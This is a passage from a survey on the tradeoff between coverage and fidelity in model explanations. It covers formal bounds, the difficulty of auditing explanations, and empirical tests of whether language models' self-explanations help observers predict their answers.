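- **Sharpness** is the probability that the score of a random word, chosen from the whole dataset, falls outside the range.

The table compares two ranges for words more positive than "memorable", which make up 1.6% of all words.

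| Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness | Random words in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

The tight range is very informative but almost never right, while the loose range is usually right but contains so many words that it gives little information about positive words in particular. A range from −1 to 1 would be valid for every word in every sentence, but its sharpness would be zero.

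When explanations can be vague, coverage, fidelity and size are not enough to judge them. "The decision depends on income and other factors" is short and true for every loan applicant, but it doesn't help anyone predict a decision. Language models' explanations of their own answers can be vague in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues also spent about three hours writing a nine-rule summary of the whole sentiment model. It covered every word and was valid for 89.4% of words in new sentences, but its sharpness was only 26.2%, meaning its ranges would also fit a random word's score about 74% of the time. The rule for strongly negative adjectives was much sharper, at 83.5%, but covered just 3.2% of words. Common words such as "the" and "of" made up nearly half of all words, and their scores were surprisingly hard to predict. A range from −0.05 to 0.05, which treats these words as unimportant, contained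 their scores only 64% of the time.

Using a separate range for each word also worked poorly. Ranges based on 30 sentences produced more than 500 rules, which still covered less than 60% of the words in new sentences.

### When a few explanations are enough

A short summary works best when a model behaves in a few distinct ways and each is simple to describe. Seppäläinen and colleagues created data with four clusters, each with its own linear formula. ExplainReduce recovered formulas close to the originals and assigned most new inputs to the right formula. That test was designed to suit the method, but the result was similar for a random forest that classifies particle jets. Four proxies, chosen from 500 explanations, were consistent with what physicists know about how quark jets differ from gluon jets.

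Summaries of language models can vary widely in how well they match the model. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) studied two language models that judge whether prompts are harmful. Their method, GloVE, groups the reasons for individual judgements into broader concepts and turns these into rules. Across seven datasets, the rules' fidelity, or the share of judgements they matched, ranged from 57% to 98%. It was at least 97% for both judges on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a good judge gives nearly every prompt the same label and there is little to summarize. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, fidelity was 83% for one judge and 57% for the other, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the data.

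How explanations are combined also affects the summary's faithfulness. *L2GTX* (2026) groups similar explanations of time-series classifiers, and merging them into fewer groups barely changed faithfulness. *INSIGHTS* (2026), by contrast, attributes the low fidelity of another time-series method's global explanations to averaging over the whole dataset, which can blur effects that depend on context. If a feature raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it for the rest, its average effect may be close to zero, while a separate explanation for each half would describe it correctly.

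*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) looks for a small set of features that divides the inputs into groups in which the model behaves consistently. Income and age would do this for the loan model. However, a few features can produce many groups. Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no features, and each one reverses the effect of a different numerical feature. These ten features have 1,024 combinations, each with its own linear formula, so five linear proxies would match the model badly. But ten short statements about which feature reverses which effect would describe all 1,024 formulas.

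## What has been proved about narrow and broad explanations

In most of the experiments so far, explanations of a given size became less faithful as they covered more inputs, but there were exceptions. A few short proofs show how much of this pattern is unavoidable. Other results show that narrow explanations also have disadvantages, such as being harder to check.

### Shrinking a region

Fix a limit on size and let $G$ be all the explanations within it. For a region $R$, the lowest worst-case error that any of them can achieve is

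$$E(R) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{x \in R}\; d(f(x), g(x))$$

where $d$ is the distance between two outputs. If $R$ lies inside a wider region $R'$, then $E(R) \le E(R')$. To see why, take the best explanation for the wide region and use it on the narrow one. Its largest error is now a maximum over fewer inputs, so it can't have gone up, and the best explanation for the narrow region does at least as well. This needs no assumptions about the model, the form of the explanation or the distribution of inputs.

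For a yes-or-no model, the worst-case error is 0 if the explanation is perfect and 1 if it makes even one mistake. The result therefore means only that if some rule of a given length is perfect on a wide region, some rule of that length is perfect on any part of it.

This rule does not hold for average fidelity, as the loan example showed. "Approved if and only if income is at least 40" matches the model for 96% of all applicants but only 93.3% of those who earn at least 40, who are the harder cases. No other single condition matches the model more often in either group.

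A weaker guarantee holds for average fidelity. Splitting the inputs into non-overlapping groups and giving each group its own best rule yields an average fidelity, weighted by group size, at least as high as that of the best single rule, because every group could have used that rule. The size of the improvement depends on the split. Splitting applicants at an income of 40 doesn't improve fidelity, but splitting them at age 25 raises it to 100% with one income threshold per group.

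The neighbourhoods of local explanations usually overlap, and then even this guarantee fails. For example, a model might have three equally common inputs in a row and output "yes" only for the middle one. If an explanation can only be a constant answer, the best global explanation is "no", which is right for two thirds of inputs. Suppose each input's neighbourhood contains itself and the inputs next to it. The neighbourhood at either end holds one "yes" and one "no", so any constant is right half the time. The middle neighbourhood holds all three inputs, so the best constant is right two thirds of the time. The local explanations therefore have an average fidelity of 5/9, lower than the global explanation's 2/3.

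### When the region is a free choice

Someone who can choose any region at all can leave out the hard cases instead of the easy ones. Suppose a rule agrees with the model on a share $a$ of all inputs, and we want a region with coverage $c$. The inputs in the region on which the rule is right make up at most $a$ of all inputs, and also at most $c$. The best possible fidelity is therefore

$$\frac{\min(a, c)}{c} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

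To get the highest fidelity at a given coverage, we fill the region with inputs on which the rule is right and add others only when those run out. If a few inputs are very common, we may not be able to match the coverage exactly. Fidelity can be perfect until coverage reaches $a$, the share of inputs on which the rule is right, and after that it has to fall.

The loan model approves 56% of applicants, so the rule "approved, whatever the features" can have perfect fidelity at 56% coverage, 70% fidelity at 80% coverage, and 56% fidelity for everyone. But to be perfect at 56% coverage, the rule must apply to exactly the applicants the model approves. Describing that region takes the same three conditions as the full model, so the rule and its region together are no simpler than the model.

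This happens with any model that has two possible outputs. Let $A$ be the set of all inputs on which the rule is right. Anyone who knows the rule and $A$ can reconstruct the model by using the rule's output inside $A$ and the opposite output outside it. Together, the descriptions of the rule and $A$ must therefore be at least about as long as the shortest description of the model. Smaller regions can have much shorter descriptions. "Income at least 60" takes one condition and covers 40% of applicants with no errors, but it gives up 16 percentage points of coverage in exchange for its shorter description.

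### How long an exact explanation has to be

Comparing the length of a rule list with that of a neural network requires a common unit. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" is that an explanation $g$ must differ from the model $f$ on at least one input if

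$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is very short. If $g$ and $f$ agreed on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ couldn't be larger than $K(g)$.

The theorem is true, but it guarantees only a single mismatch, which could be on an input that never occurs. It is also hard to apply to a particular network. A network with a million weights that has learned the loan model perfectly has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program with three conditions gives the same outputs. We therefore can't judge from the number of weights whether a short exact explanation exists, and no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. A short program can also be very hard to understand.

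Rao also states a local–global lemma that the errors of the best local explanations average no more than the error of the best global explanation with the same complexity limit. This follows from the result about shrinking regions, since each neighbourhood is part of the whole input space. Rao doesn't restrict the type of error in the lemma but proves it only for worst-case error. The example of three inputs in a row shows that it fails for average error.

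### Checking the stronger bounds

Several of Rao's other theorems would be more informative, because they concern how large the error must be or how fast the explanation must grow, but some of the proofs have gaps.

Rao claims that if a model's outputs are completely random, every explanation shorter than about $2^n - n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the $2^n$ possible inputs, where $n$ is the number of yes-or-no features. This is false, because an explanation could list the correct outputs for 60% of the inputs and, for the rest, give whichever output is more common among them. It would need only a little over $0.6 \times 2^n$ bits and would be wrong on at most 20% of all inputs.

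The argument does work for shorter explanations. Any fixed explanation has a probability of at most $e^{-2^n/8}$ of matching a random model on at least three quarters of the inputs. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of up to $k$ bits, so it is very unlikely that any of them does this well unless $k$ is at least about $0.18 \times 2^n$. With 20 features, that is about 189,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes. This is a strong result about random models, but learned models aren't random. They work on new inputs only because they have picked up some pattern, and an explanation can use that pattern too.

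Rao's next bounds are for models whose numerical output changes by at most $Lr$ when the input moves a distance $r$. To explain such a model to within an error of $\delta$, one can divide the input space into a grid of cells and give one output for each. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, with $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the grid needs 64 cells for two features and about 1.1 trillion for ten. If the inputs that occur lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the explanation needs only the cells along that surface.

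These are upper bounds, since a particular model may have a much shorter explanation. Rao also claims a lower bound for every model of this kind, but the proof treats the limit on how much the output can change as a minimum. A model with a constant output is a counterexample, because it satisfies the limit and has a tiny exact explanation. However, *some* models of this kind provably need enormous explanations. A model can have a small bump in each of $N$ cells, with each bump pointing either up or down. This gives $2^N$ different models, and if the bumps are taller than $\delta$, no explanation can be within $\delta$ of two of them, so some of these models need explanations of about $N$ bits.

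We can use the same grid to work out how much shorter an explanation gets when its region is narrowed. Rao's claim that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the radius is right only when the radius is so small that one output will do for the whole neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the region into cells but doesn't count the bits needed to store an output for each cell. With ten features, halving the radius reduces the number of cells, and so the number of these bits, by a factor of about 1,000. But if the inputs are spread evenly, coverage falls by the same factor, so the explanation is no shorter relative to what it covers.

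Another of Rao's theorems gives a lower bound on average error in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof assumes that the explanation depends on the input only through the model's output, which isn't true of ordinary explanations. The loan model rejects both a 22-year-old who earns 50 and a 30-year-old who earns 30, but the explanation "approved if income is at least 40" approves the first and rejects the second, because it uses income and not the model's decision. The theorem also requires the explanation to have fewer bits than the mutual information between the model's input and output. For a yes-or-no model, this mutual information is at most one bit, so no real explanation would qualify.

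Rao concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. For any model too complex for people to grasp, this follows from the complexity gap theorem only if "negligible" means no errors on any possible input. The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation makes at least one error, so it doesn't rule out explanations that are rarely wrong.

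### Using an explanation somewhere else

In the results so far, each region can have its own best explanation. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) examines what happens when an explanation made for one neighbourhood is used in another. It first shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a linear model near the input and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error.

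Their "no free lunch" theorem applies to any class $G$ of simple models. It uses the lowest worst-case error that a member of $G$ can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on input $x$. However well an explanation from $G$ fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least $d(f, G)$. This is because every explanation in $G$ has an error of at least $d(f, G)$ on some input, so its worst error is at least that large in any neighbourhood containing that input.

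For example, the rule "approved if income is at least 60, otherwise denied" is perfect for applicants under 25 but wrong for a 30-year-old who earns 50. The theorem doesn't establish how common such inputs are, and a different explanation might fit the new neighbourhood perfectly. The theorem is also trivial when the model belongs to $G$, because $d(f, G)$ is then zero. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

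An explanation may tell us almost nothing about a model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models someone considers possible. Learning the model's output on one input rules out some of them, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning its members are less able to fit random labels.

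By this standard, a gradient, which gives the slope of the output at one point, is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because such a function can bend in any direction away from that point. Gradients become informative if we also know that the slope is limited and changes slowly, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold across a neighbourhood of the point.

Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP explanations and anchors are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, although they are informative about shallow ones. An anchor states the region it covers but allows some exceptions there, so a deep enough tree can match it on almost the whole region while giving arbitrary outputs on any finite list of inputs. I think this makes their standard too strict for some purposes. An anchor that is right for 95% of the applicants it covers helps someone predict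 the decision for the next one, even if the underlying tree could be extremely complicated.

### What an outside auditor can check

Rejected applicants might pool the decisions and explanations they received to check whether the explanations were true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this would take. The auditor gets a random sample of inputs, each with the model's output, a local explanation and the region it covers, but can't run the model on any other inputs.

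An explanation's local mass is its coverage. The locality $\lambda$ is the smallest local mass of any explanation the method gives. The auditor has to estimate how many inputs have a bad explanation, one whose rule disagrees with the model on at least a share $\gamma$ of the explanation's region.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs that fall in its region, and these are rare when the region is small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing procedure, there is a model and an explanation method for which the procedure gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the sample size is at most

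$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\, \lambda^{1 - c_1 \varepsilon}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error the auditor will tolerate, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\varepsilon$, the required sample size is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. The explanations in the proof are as simple as anchors, and each gives a constant output inside a box-shaped region. The theorem assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, that $\varepsilon$ is below 1/48, and that $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$.

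They also give a procedure that works. It splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations for the other. The data it needs grows as

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\, \gamma^2 \varepsilon_1^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithms, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_2$ is the tolerance on the estimated share of bad explanations. If $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are both 0.1, the second term is 100,000 for a locality of 10% and a million for 1%.

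The numbers get much worse with many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres that are very close together, and the model gives the middle sphere a different output from the other two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere, with a ball around the point as its region, is either wrong on at least a sixth of that region or has a local mass of at most $3^{1-d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one input in 1.16 billion. An auditor with a million inputs would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding another input in the region.

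They designed this example to be difficult, and they think auditing anchors is feasible for tables with few features. In the original tests of Anchors, even the narrowest rules covered 1.1% of inputs on average, so a sample of 10,000 would include about 110 inputs from a region of that size. But locality depends on the narrowest rule, not the average, and a few people close to the decision boundary may have very narrow rules.

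The problem also depends on the auditor having limited access to the model. An auditor who can run the model on new inputs from a chosen region needs only about 740 of them to estimate one explanation's fidelity to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, however small the region is. This number follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, but the auditor needs a way to generate realistic inputs in the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also argue that auditors need more access to the model, but add that passing such a check wouldn't be enough to make an explanation trustworthy.

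### Explanations that nobody else receives

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* deals with a similar problem but counts explanations instead of measuring regions. It defines an explanation method as consistent if inputs that receive the same explanation get the same output. A method is sufficient if each explanation predicts the right output for every input to which it applies, including those that received a different explanation. For anchors, sufficiency equals average precision.

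We can estimate either property from a sample, but only if explanations are shared between inputs. The paper proves that a sample of size

$$n \ge N \cdot \frac{12}{\varepsilon} \log \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough to keep the mean squared error below $\varepsilon$, where $N$ is the number of different explanations the method can give. If every explanation is unique, no sample is large enough. The proof describes two methods that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one is perfectly consistent and sufficient and the other scores only 0.5 on both.

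The formula greatly overstates how many inputs are needed. In one experiment, the model was a decision tree with 2,048 leaves that served as its own explanation, so the true scores were 1. For a typical error of 0.1, the formula requires about 14 million inputs, but the estimate reached 0.9 with only 4,300 inputs. A tree with 64 leaves needed very few inputs.

Another experiment used a classifier of film reviews and an "explanation" that highlighted every word. This is perfectly faithful in a trivial sense, because two reviews with the same words get the same output. But no two reviews in the sample had the same explanation, so there was nothing to compare and both estimates were zero.

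Demanding more precision can make explanations harder to verify. In one example, two anchors explained a model's prediction for a 38-year-old farm worker, one with a precision threshold of 0.5 and the other with a threshold of 0.95. The stricter anchor was right for 98% of the people it applied to, compared with 95% for the looser one. But it applied to 1,690 people in the test data, compared with 7,438 for the looser one, and only 53 people received exactly that explanation, compared with 2,364.

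### Fitting narrow explanations to limited data

Narrow regions also cause trouble for methods that fit their explanations to a fixed set of real inputs. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, study how well such explanations predict the model on nearby inputs that weren't used to fit them. They prove that the average squared error on new inputs is at most the error on the original inputs plus a term that grows with

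$$\rho \cdot \mathcal{R}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ measures how flexible the local explanations are, and typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a dataset of $m$ inputs. The factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they are all the same and $\sqrt{m}$ if they are completely separate.

In a simple case, where each neighbourhood contains a share $s$ of the inputs, $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt{s}$. The extra term is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{sm}$, where $sm$ is the number of inputs in a neighbourhood. With 10,000 inputs, $1/\sqrt{sm}$ is 0.1 if each neighbourhood contains 1% of them, but 1 if each contains only one input, which makes the bound useless. Widening the neighbourhoods reduces this term but usually raises the error on the original inputs, because a simple explanation has to fit more of them.

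Li and colleagues found both effects when they explained neural networks trained on several public datasets. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the error on the inputs used for fitting rose steadily, but the error on new inputs fell over part of the range. The narrowest explanations were therefore not the best for new inputs. This is consistent with the result about shrinking regions, which is about the best possible explanation, not the one a method finds with limited data.

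The theorem assumes that the model and the neighbourhoods were fixed in advance using other data, and it covers only the average error over all inputs. With many features, the neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, and then the bound gives no useful guarantee. This problem matters much less for LIME, which can generate as many samples as it needs.

### Which explanations are harder to compute

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that for some models, but not all, an explanation of a single prediction is easier to find than one that holds for every input. They consider models with yes-or-no features and look for the smallest set of features that determines the output. A local set only has to determine the output for one input, as in the abductive explanations described earlier, while a global set has to do so for every input, whatever values its features take.

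| Model | Smallest local set | Smallest global set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Fast | co-NP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | co-NP-complete |

"Fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known algorithm is fast in every case for NP-complete or co-NP-complete problems, and computer scientists believe that $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are even harder.

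For linear classifiers, the local problem is easy because each feature's weight and value show how much it contributes to the prediction, while the global problem has to account for every possible input. For trees and neural networks, the local problem is the harder one because a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sets, and finding the smallest may mean searching through them. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is only one minimal global set, so an algorithm can try removing features one at a time, in any order, and always reach that set.

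A global set is easier to find partly because it is less informative. It contains every feature that ever affects the output, so for a network that makes some use of all its features, it is the full list. It also doesn't show how the features affect the output. In the loan example, the global set is income and age for all applicants, but knowing this isn't enough to predict any decision. For an applicant who earns 90, income alone determines the decision. The smallest local set is never larger than the global set, because the global set is sufficient for every input.

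These results are about the hardest cases, but in practice logic solvers often find local sets quickly, though not necessarily the smallest ones. Allowing exceptions doesn't make the problem easy. Bassan and colleagues also consider calculating a rule's precision, which is how often the output stays the same when some features are fixed and the others vary freely. This is fast for decision trees, but for linear classifiers and neural networks it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, for both local and global explanations.

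## Early tests of language models explaining their own answers

Self-explanations have no formal region or rule, so researchers can't calculate their coverage and fidelity directly. Instead, they ask an observer to read an explanation and predict how the model will answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues used this method to measure both sides of the tradeoff in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024, first released in 2023), and several later tests build on their work.

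### Predicting answers to related questions

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it answers "no", both answers are correct, but the explanation misled the reader about how the model decides.

GPT-4 also contradicted its own explanation when Chen and colleagues asked it about food in Casablanca. It said that it is hard to get a BLT there, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. But when they asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

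The test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a question and record its answer and explanation.
2. Have GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write follow-up questions (counterfactuals) whose answers an observer should be able to guess from the explanation.
3. Ask an observer which answer the explanation entails for each follow-up, and discard any follow-up for which it entails none.
4. Put the remaining follow-ups to the model and compare its answers with the observer's predictions.

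Let $C$ be the set of remaining follow-ups, $f(x)$ the model's answer to follow-up $x$, and $h(x)$ the observer's prediction. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[h(x) = f(x)] \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C|(|C|-1)}\sum_{x \ne x'} \alpha(x, x')$$

Precision is the share of predictions that are right. Generality is one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between two follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues measured similarity in three ways: by shared word sequences (BLEU), by shared individual words (Jaccard), and by comparing numerical representations of the questions' meaning (cosine). "Humans do not consume meat" should have higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it determines the answers to a wider variety of questions.

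### How precise the explanations were

The first task was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. In the second, which used human preference data from online forums, the model had to pick the more helpful of two replies to a post. The model explained its answers either in a chain of thought before answering or in a post-hoc explanation afterward.

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
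|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Human preferences | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's on both tasks. Writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to help because the model can use a chain of thought when it answers. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

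A precision of about 80% on StrategyQA is less impressive given that random guessing would get 50%. When people explained their own answers and then answered follow-up questions, their explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's explanations on the same questions. Some of this gap may come from memory, because people who have just written an explanation can try to stay consistent with it.

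To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This was worse than chance, presumably because the model still used its own knowledge to answer the follow-ups.

The explanations were more precise on the preference task, although the models answered fewer questions correctly there (66.7%, compared with 75.9% on StrategyQA). Chen and colleagues suggest that precision depends more on how complicated the model's decision process is than on how difficult the task is. But the follow-ups may have been easier to predict. If one of two replies is plainly better, an observer can guess the model's choice without any explanation. The test had no comparison group of observers who saw no explanations.

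### Why precision and generality were unrelated

If broader explanations are less faithful, precision should fall as generality rises. Chen and colleagues had four explanations for each question, one from each combination of model and method. They calculated the correlation between precision and generality across those four, then averaged the correlations over all questions.

| Task | BLEU | Cosine | Jaccard |
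|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.017 | 0.002 | −0.007 |
| Human preferences | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

All of these are close to zero, which seems to count against the tradeoff, but generality measures how varied the follow-up questions are, which can differ greatly from coverage. "All birds can fly" settles the questions "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?". Without the common word "can", the two questions contain three different words and share one of them, so their Jaccard generality is 0.67. An explanation that mentions only that bacon is pork and that Casablanca is in Morocco settles "Is bacon pork?" and "Is Casablanca in Morocco?". These questions share only common words, so their generality is 1, higher than the score for the claim about all birds, even though the explanation contains just two isolated facts.

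Generality also depends on how the follow-ups are generated. On StrategyQA, the average BLEU generality was 72.9% with follow-ups from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 43.6% with follow-ups from Polyjuice, an older program that edits the original question without reading the explanation. In their 2023 preprint, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that language models probably miss many of the questions an explanation could settle, and said that users should choose the kinds of follow-ups they care about.

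Even a perfect measure of coverage might have shown no correlation, because the tradeoff limits only the best explanations of a given size. For the loan model, the rule "Aged 25 or over, so denied" covers 80% of applicants and "Under 25, so approved" covers only 20%, yet each is right for 40% of the applicants it covers. The broader rule is no less precise because both rules are far from the best available. The experiment did not fix the length of the self-explanations or make them as precise as they could be.

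The measurements were noisy too. Each StrategyQA explanation had ten follow-ups, of which observers could use about six. With so few, an explanation's measured precision is typically off by around 16 percentage points, while the averages for the four kinds of explanation differ by only seven. This noise pulls correlations towards zero. Chen and colleagues also report that the correlation was statistically significant for under 3% of questions, but a test on only four explanations per question has very little chance of detecting a real correlation.

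The result is therefore weak evidence about the tradeoff in either direction. But it suggests that readers can't judge a self-explanation's precision by how broad it seems.

Readers can't judge an explanation's precision by how convincing it seems. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning its factual correctness and logical coherence. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.39, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the result. Noise in the precision scores could still have hidden a modest relationship. Chen and colleagues warn that training models to produce answers people approve of may not make their explanations more precise.

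### Comparing explanations with no explanation

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) added the comparison that the earlier test lacked. Their benchmark, *ALMANACS*, measures whether an observer can predict a model's behaviour better with explanations than without them.

It covers 12 topics related to safety, such as moral dilemmas and power-seeking. Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap. Some of the phrases appear only in the test questions, so observers have to apply what they learned from the explanations to new situations. Mills and colleagues avoided questions with objectively correct answers, because explanations of those might help observers just by teaching them about the subject, without revealing anything about the model.

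Mills and colleagues used GPT-4 as the observer. For each test question, they gave it the ten most similar training questions and the model's answers, with or without the model's explanations of those answers. They never gave it an explanation of the answer it had to predict. GPT-4 then estimated the probability that the model would say "yes". They scored these estimates by their KL divergence from the model's own probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match.

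The tests used two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's average error was 0.10 with or without self-explanations, while the larger model's rose from 0.08 to 0.10 when they were included. Nearly all of that increase came from questions about situational awareness (what a model knows about its own circumstances), where the explanations raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27. Three other kinds of explanation, including lists of the words that influenced the model most, didn't reliably help either.

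GPT-4 could use explanations when they were good. Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula of their own that added up a weighted score for each gap. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description of which gaps and phrases mattered most, and 0.16 with the exact weights. These explanations described how the formula worked across the whole template, whereas a self-explanation accounted for one answer. That may be part of why they helped more than self-explanations, although small models may also be bad at explaining themselves.

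Ten people made predictions for a sample of the questions, and no kind of explanation clearly helped them overall. Self-explanations did help them with questions about hiring decisions, where GPT-4 had done equally well without any.

### Explaining summaries and medical advice

An observer can't predict every word of a long answer. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the model's output for a follow-up input. The tasks were summarizing news stories and giving medical suggestions. A follow-up input counted only if it contained everything the explanation relied on, such as all the symptoms it listed. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, as checked by people.

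| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automated test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave similar results. Generality was around 0.6 to 0.7 for summaries and 0.2 for medical suggestions, and the explanations of summaries were usually more precise.

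The more general explanations were also more precise, contrary to what the tradeoff would suggest. For summaries, however, the model was instructed to describe only abstract themes and warned that it would be "HEAVILY penalized" for being too specific. One sample explanation in the prompt recommends starting with the subject's key decision or action, then giving the reasons for its success and the main outcomes, all of which almost any competent news summary would include. In ExSum's terms, these explanations have low sharpness, and a reader might have predicted much the same without them. Limpijankit and colleagues had no comparison group that could reveal this.

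The medical explanations were far more specific. One applied only to patients who had had persistent nasal discharge and frequent sneezing for over three months. The model's advice often left out what its explanation had led people to expect, even though such narrow conditions should make precision easier to achieve.

Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% of those for summaries. But precision rose to 1.00 when the model could see its original explanation while answering the follow-up. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the low scores come from the model departing from its explanations.

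### Controlled edits and human users

When a language model writes follow-up questions freely, they can differ from the original question in many ways at once. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compares these with four controlled kinds of edits to StrategyQA questions. In the main human test, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

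| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by language models | 53% | 53% |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With the explanations, people's overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But the explanations made people much more confident in their predictions, raising average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

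Chen and colleagues also used the last type of follow-up, but their precision scores of around 80% were much higher than the accuracy here. One reason is that they discarded any question the explanation didn't settle, whereas these participants had to guess every time.

Language models used as observers seemed to benefit much more. In one test, GPT-3.5 used GPT-4's chains of thought to predict its answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written, and overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. But GPT-3.5 could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. The explanations led it to guess on 91% of questions instead of 57%, while its accuracy on those guesses rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, about half the reported gain.

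The main effect of the explanations was to widen the range of questions to which the observer applied them. That is a benefit if precision is maintained, as it was here. But the language-model observers' predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, so their results may be a poor guide to how people would do.

An explanation that improves predictions of a model's answers doesn't necessarily reveal anything particular to that model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three small models on questions about short passages, with GPT-5-mini as the observer. Chains of thought improved the observer's predictions of the models' answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, and post-hoc explanations by only 3 to 4. But Llama 3's chains of thought also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with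 24.0 for Llama 3 itself. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers.

### The region a reader supplies

Unlike an Anchors rule, a self-explanation usually gives a reason without specifying which inputs it applies to. A reader can't tell from the word "because" whether the reason is enough by itself or what would override it.

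One of the follow-ups in the study with human users illustrates this. The model had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley, because Oscars and pins have different purposes, shapes and weights, and the Oscars would probably get damaged. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if modified to match their size, shape and weight. This removes some of the model's reasons and leaves others. The explanation doesn't specify which ones were essential, so a reader can't tell whether it still applies.

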